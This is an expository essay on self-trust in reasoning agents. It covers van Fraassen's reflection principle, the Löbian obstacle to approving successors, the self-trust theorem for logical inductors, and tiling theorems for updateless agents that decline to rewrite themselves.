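The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's later beliefs in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His *reflection principle* is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

If you learned that you would be 80 per cent confident tomorrow that it will rain on Sunday, you should be 80 per cent confident now.

The principle has well-known exceptions. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not become confident now that they can fly. William Talbott pointed out that people forget what they had for dinner, so someone who ate spaghetti tonight should not doubt it now just because they expect to be unsure of it next year. Odysseus, who expected the Sirens to change his mind, also had reason to ignore his later opinion. The principle is plausible only if the later self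 will have reasoned well and forgotten nothing relevant.

A logically omniscient agent that is certain of meeting these conditions satisfies the principle automatically. Suppose a detective expects a fingerprint report tomorrow. There is a 0.6 chance that it will implicate Miss Scarlet, which would raise the detective's credence in her guilt to 0.9, and a 0.4 chance that it will not, which would lower it to 0.15. The detective's credence today must therefore be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Tomorrow's credence will be 0.9 only if the report implicates her, so today's credence, conditional on tomorrow's being 0.9, is also 0.9.

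This derivation requires the detective to know today how each possible report would bear on the case. The laws of probability do not provide this knowledge for the result of an unfinished calculation, because an agent that obeys them is already certain of every logical truth. An agent that expects to find out tomorrow whether a number is prime may believe that its answer will be correct, but that belief is about the reliability of its own reasoning and needs separate support.

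### Successors that act only on proof

Early research on the problem studied agents that take an action only after proving that it will achieve their goal. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to work this way, but considered proof-based reasoning the best formal model of abstract reasoning available in 2015.

Suppose such an agent wants to leave a decision to a successor that uses the same axioms and rule. Whatever the successor does, it will have proved that its action achieves the goal. The agent tries to approve the successor on this basis.

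1. By reading the successor's program, the agent proves that the successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action achieves the goal.
2. To conclude that the successor will achieve the goal, the agent also needs to prove "if the axioms prove that this action achieves the goal, then it does".
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove that sentence only if they already prove that the action achieves the goal.

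The agent can therefore approve the successor only if it can prove in advance that each action the successor might take would work. Knowing that the successor uses the same proof system is not enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the difficulty exists even before the agent changes anything, since the agent cannot affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

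An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones. Suppose an agent uses a set of axioms plus the claim that everything those axioms prove is true. It can trust a successor that uses the original set alone. But that successor can trust only agents with even weaker axioms, so an agent that starts ten levels up can approve a chain of ten successors, the last of which can't approve any. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents, each able to justify activating the next, without their ability to prove theorems falling below a set level.

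*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has the easier problem of deciding whether to accept the second agent's judgement about a particular action. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making part of its code off limits. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish what the whole system will do even though its code changes. Both proposals allow for conclusions that nobody foresaw, but they rely on something fixed to check those conclusions, so the agent never hands over the decision completely.

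Trusting a later self without any reason leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, and any day will do. Each day it assumes that a later self will press it, so it does something else. If every later self makes the same assumption, nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents tend to be consistent but are untrustworthy, because their beliefs about their later selves are false.

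*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem also makes several standard epistemic logics that assume logical omniscience inconsistent if their language includes self-referential sentences about what the agent knows or believes. In the logics of knowledge, the agent knows that whatever it knows is true. If Löb's theorem applies to knowledge as it does to proof, the agent then knows every statement, including the false ones. The usual logic of belief has the same problem because of its rule that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this. Many applications in economics and computer science can keep the standard logics because they never use such sentences, but a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning cannot.

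### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason to expect this is that an agent can lose confidence when it combines uncertain premises. An agent that is certain of A and of "if A then B" has to be certain of B, but if it has a credence of 0.9 in each premise, its credence in B can be as low as 0.8. The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly combines premises in this way, so replacing "provable" with "at least 90 per cent likely" makes the proof fail. This removes an obstacle to self-trust but does not supply a reason for it, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not go on to prove that probabilistic agents trust themselves.

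Logical inductors learn some trust in their later selves. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider an easily generated series of sentences, one for each day n, and a much later day f(n), such as day 2^n. They prove that as n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the inductor's forecast, made that same day, of the sentence's price on day f(n). If the inductor values a ticket on "this number is prime" at 50 cents, it may expect to know the answer later, but it still expects the later price to be about 50 cents on average.

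This part of the detective's calculation survives, but it is too weak to count as trust. An agent could have a credence of 0.5 in a sentence and believe that its later self will work out the answer, then go mad and assign 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later credence is still 0.5.

A stronger condition, which resembles van Fraassen's principle, cannot hold for every sentence. It requires that if the agent supposes its later credence in a sentence will be above p, its credence now should be at least p. One exception is a sentence that amounts to "my price for this sentence on the later day will be below 80 cents". If the agent supposes that the later price will be above 80 cents, the sentence is false, so a sensible agent gives it a credence of 0 instead of at least 0.8. The agent now has an advantage over its later self because the supposition gives it exact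 information about the later price.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by blurring the information. They give each possible later price a weight, which is 0 at or below p, rises steadily over a narrow margin above p, and is 1 beyond that margin. Their *self-trust* theorem is

E_n[weight × truth] ≳ p × E_n[weight].

Here E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and "truth" is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as n grows". For ordinary sentences, the inequality means that the inductor trusts that a high later price will be deserved. For the sentence about its own price, the left side is 0, because the sentence is false whenever the weight is above 0. The inductor therefore learns to expect a later price at most slightly above 80 cents.

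The theorem could justify the figure of 90 per cent in the two-door example. Suppose an agent faces a long series of such rooms and expects that, by the time it must choose a door, the market will price "the number is prime" either above 90 cents or below 10. In the long run, it should expect the favoured door to have the prize at least about 90 per cent of the time, so entering is worth at least about 7. It can conclude this without knowing which door the market will favour.

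As with other results about logical inductors, the guarantee applies to series of sentences in the long run, so it does not cover the first room the agent enters. It also holds only if the later self is the same inductor after more thinking, which excludes someone who expects to take Christensen's drug. Finally, it concerns only beliefs, so a later self with excellent beliefs could still make choices the present self would want to prevent.

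### An agent with no wish to rewrite itself

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), an earlier self trusts a later self's choices if it would not prefer to modify the later self when given the chance. A way of deciding *tiles* if agents that use it do not want to change how their later selves decide. The term comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. Causal decision theory does not tile, because a causal reasoner who hears about Newcomb's predictor early enough would want to become someone who takes one box.

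Demski and colleagues look for updateless agents that tile, and describe their proofs as mathematical sketches. Every such proof must assume a fair environment, since an unfair one could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Fairness is enough for UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same visible behaviour as some policy that does not, and so cannot be worth more. But UDT 1.1 makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

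UDT 1.0 picks one action at a time. A first proof that it trusts itself assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the proof establishes self-trust only by assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem gives the agent a better reason to trust itself.

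Suppose the agent makes one choice now and another later. Let V(a) be the expected utility, under the agent's prior, of taking action a now, and let V(a, b) be the expected utility of taking a now and b later. A self-modifying action m forces the later self to take some action b_m. The theorem is that, under five assumptions, m is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

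*Limited Self-Modification* allows m to fix only one later response, which cannot itself be another modification. This rules out long chains of changes.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* assumes that doing m is worth exactly as much as doing m′ now and then freely taking b_m later. The action m′ looks just like m but changes nothing. If m is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, m′ is the robot pretending to do so.

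*Faith in Joint Argmax* compares two ways of describing a later action. The best pair is the present action and later action that together have the highest expected utility, excluding present actions that modify the agent. β is the description "whichever later action belongs to the best pair". The assumption is that the agent expects at least as much utility from its best present action followed by β as the best pair's actual expected utility under its credences.

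*Action Coordination* uses another description, γ, for "whichever later action looks best on its own". The agent has to be certain that β and γ pick out the same action. This condition fails in the problem with the red and green buttons if the agent expects its other self to press red. Red then looks best on its own, but pressing green both times is the best pair of actions, and the agent would choose to rewire itself to press green.

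*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* requires the agent to be certain that its later self will do whatever γ describes. The agent does not have to know which action that is.

The proof is a chain of comparisons, in which a ranges over present actions that leave the agent unmodified.

1. V(m) = V(m′, b_m), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m′, b_m) ≤ max_a V(a, b_m), because m′ is one of the actions that leave the agent unmodified.
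3. max_a V(a, b_m) ≤ max_b max_a V(a, b), because b_m is one of the possible later actions.
4. max_b max_a V(a, b) ≤ max_a V(a, β), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. max_a V(a, β) = max_a V(a, γ), by Action Coordination.
6. max_a V(a, γ) = max_a V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do what γ describes, so supposing it changes nothing.

Comparing the first and last quantities gives V(m) ≤ max_a V(a), so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Step 6 also requires the agent to give each present action a positive probability, because it has to suppose that it takes that action.

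### Knowing the value but not the door

The agent in this proof follows the Vingean principle in one respect, since it can approve its later decision without knowing what the decision will be, but it must know how good the decision will be. Demski and colleagues call this almost a violation of the principle and compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move.

In the two-door example, suppose the number is prime and the prior reflects this. Entering and opening door A is worth 8, entering and opening door B is worth −2, and staying out is worth 4. The best pair is worth 8, so Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect at least 8 from entering and then opening whichever door belongs to the best pair, even though it doesn't yet know which door that is. Only an agent that is sure its later calculation will come out right can expect that much.

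Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the calculation will pick the wrong door. It then values entering at 7, as before. A modification that made it enter and open door A would be worth 8, so the agent would prefer to modify itself. That seems reasonable, in the same way that it is reasonable for someone who has solved a problem and expects to be tired later to write the answer down.

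The assumption is much less demanding if the agent has no idea which door is right. Entering and opening either door is then worth 3, while staying out is worth 4. The best pair therefore involves staying out, and the agent can easily expect to get 4. The assumption requires omniscience again only when an agent's expectations about particular actions are better than its expectations about its own later choice.

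Demski and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. First, the proof requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations, which can produce paradoxes of self-reference. No computer could run the known framework for avoiding these paradoxes. Second, the limit on self-modification is severe. They expect that a better theorem could relax it only partly, because an agent that learns from experience can never finish observing the results of a permanent change.

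### Errors that shrink with practice

The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace exact knowledge with learning. It first supposes that Faith in Joint Argmax holds only up to an error ε, and concludes that a modification can then look better to the agent by at most ε. This is correct, because the 2025 proof uses the assumption only once, in step 4, which loses at most ε, and no other step enlarges the loss. In the two-door case with a one in ten chance of error, ε is 1, which is exactly how much better the modification looked.

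Steps 5 and 6 can also introduce errors if the agent is not quite certain that the descriptions refer to the same action. The draft contains a sound argument that these errors are small when the agent is nearly certain, and that the total error is the sum of all the errors.

The next task is to make the errors vanish. The draft's agent combines Bayesian logical induction with the method of a boundedly rational inductive agent, which tests the promises of competing hypotheses. It faces the same pair of choices in round after round. Let V_t be its estimate of an action's value in round t. The main theorem is that, for every self-modifying action m,

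(1/T) × Σ_{t ≤ T} max(0, V_t(m) − max_a V_t(a)) → 0 as T grows.

So the modification's apparent advantage over leaving the agent alone, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero. The agent may still prefer the modification occasionally. If it did so by a full unit in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the average after 1,000 rounds would be only 0.004. As long as Limited Self-Modification holds, an agent that acted on one of those lapses would lock in only one later response, but without that limit a single lapse could be permanent.

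The theorem requires that the agent's credences about which action is better match the facts in the long run, and that the agent can learn what each pair of actions is worth from the rewards it observes. It also still assumes independence, meaning that neither the agent's present choice nor its later one carries information about the other. This assumption fails for the tenant if signing the lease makes them less likely to accept the job.

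The draft gives an example of what can go wrong when the later action is not independent of the present one. One present action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later action. Another yields 0.8 or 0.1, so it is worse in both cases. But the second looks better if choosing the first is correlated with the later action that yields 0.2, and choosing the second is correlated with the one that yields 0.8.

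The proof uses two outside assumptions besides independence, which the author presents as the only one left. The first is that some present action is strictly best whatever the agent does later. This fails in the two-door example, where entering is better if the agent will open door A and staying out is better if it will open door B. The second is that the action with the highest true value does not modify the agent itself, which is very close to what a tiling theorem is meant to prove. The 2025 paper derives this result from assumptions about how the agent decides, whereas the draft's main theorem assumes it and adds that the agent's estimates will come to reflect it.

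A further theorem is meant to show that the conditions on the agent's credences and rewards are necessary as well as sufficient. Part of the argument is that if these conditions fail, the errors do not vanish, and so the preference for modification does not vanish either. But the errors only set an upper limit on that preference, so it could still vanish even if the errors do not.

The author offers two ways to do without independence. The first no longer requires the two choices to be unrelated, but still requires the agent's best present action to be at least as good as any alternative, whatever happens later. The agent can check this condition against its own estimates, but it may settle for a situation that satisfies the condition and miss a better one that does not. This version still assumes that the best action is not a modification and excludes the two-door example. In the proof,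 the author also values each later action by supposing that the agent takes it, which is possible only for actions with positive probability.

The second way is exploration, in which the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a modification is worth the same as some pair of actions that leaves the agent unmodified. An agent that explores this way learns to earn nearly as much on average as the best pair, so no modification can look much better for long. This argument is simpler than the 2025 proof and does not assume that the best action leaves the agent unmodified.

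Exploration brings back the danger of irreversible mistakes. The agent can test a modification by imitating it, without altering itself, but one of the pairs might include the button that destroys the world. The argument also assumes that each pair's average reward stays the same over time, which is false if other people adapt to the agent's habits. The author acknowledges that an agent with only one decision to make cannot use this method.

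If the two-door problem recurs with the same number, the exploring agent tries both doors, finds the prize behind door A and learns to enter for 8. It learns this by opening doors, without ever having to trust a later self to test whether the number is prime.

The main theorem and the version with exploration both use the estimates from a single round to value present and later actions, so the later self gains nothing from thinking in between. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem covers later thinking but not later choices. The draft leaves open how to extend its results to a successor with its own logical inductor, whose prices may differ from those of the agent that has to approve the successor.
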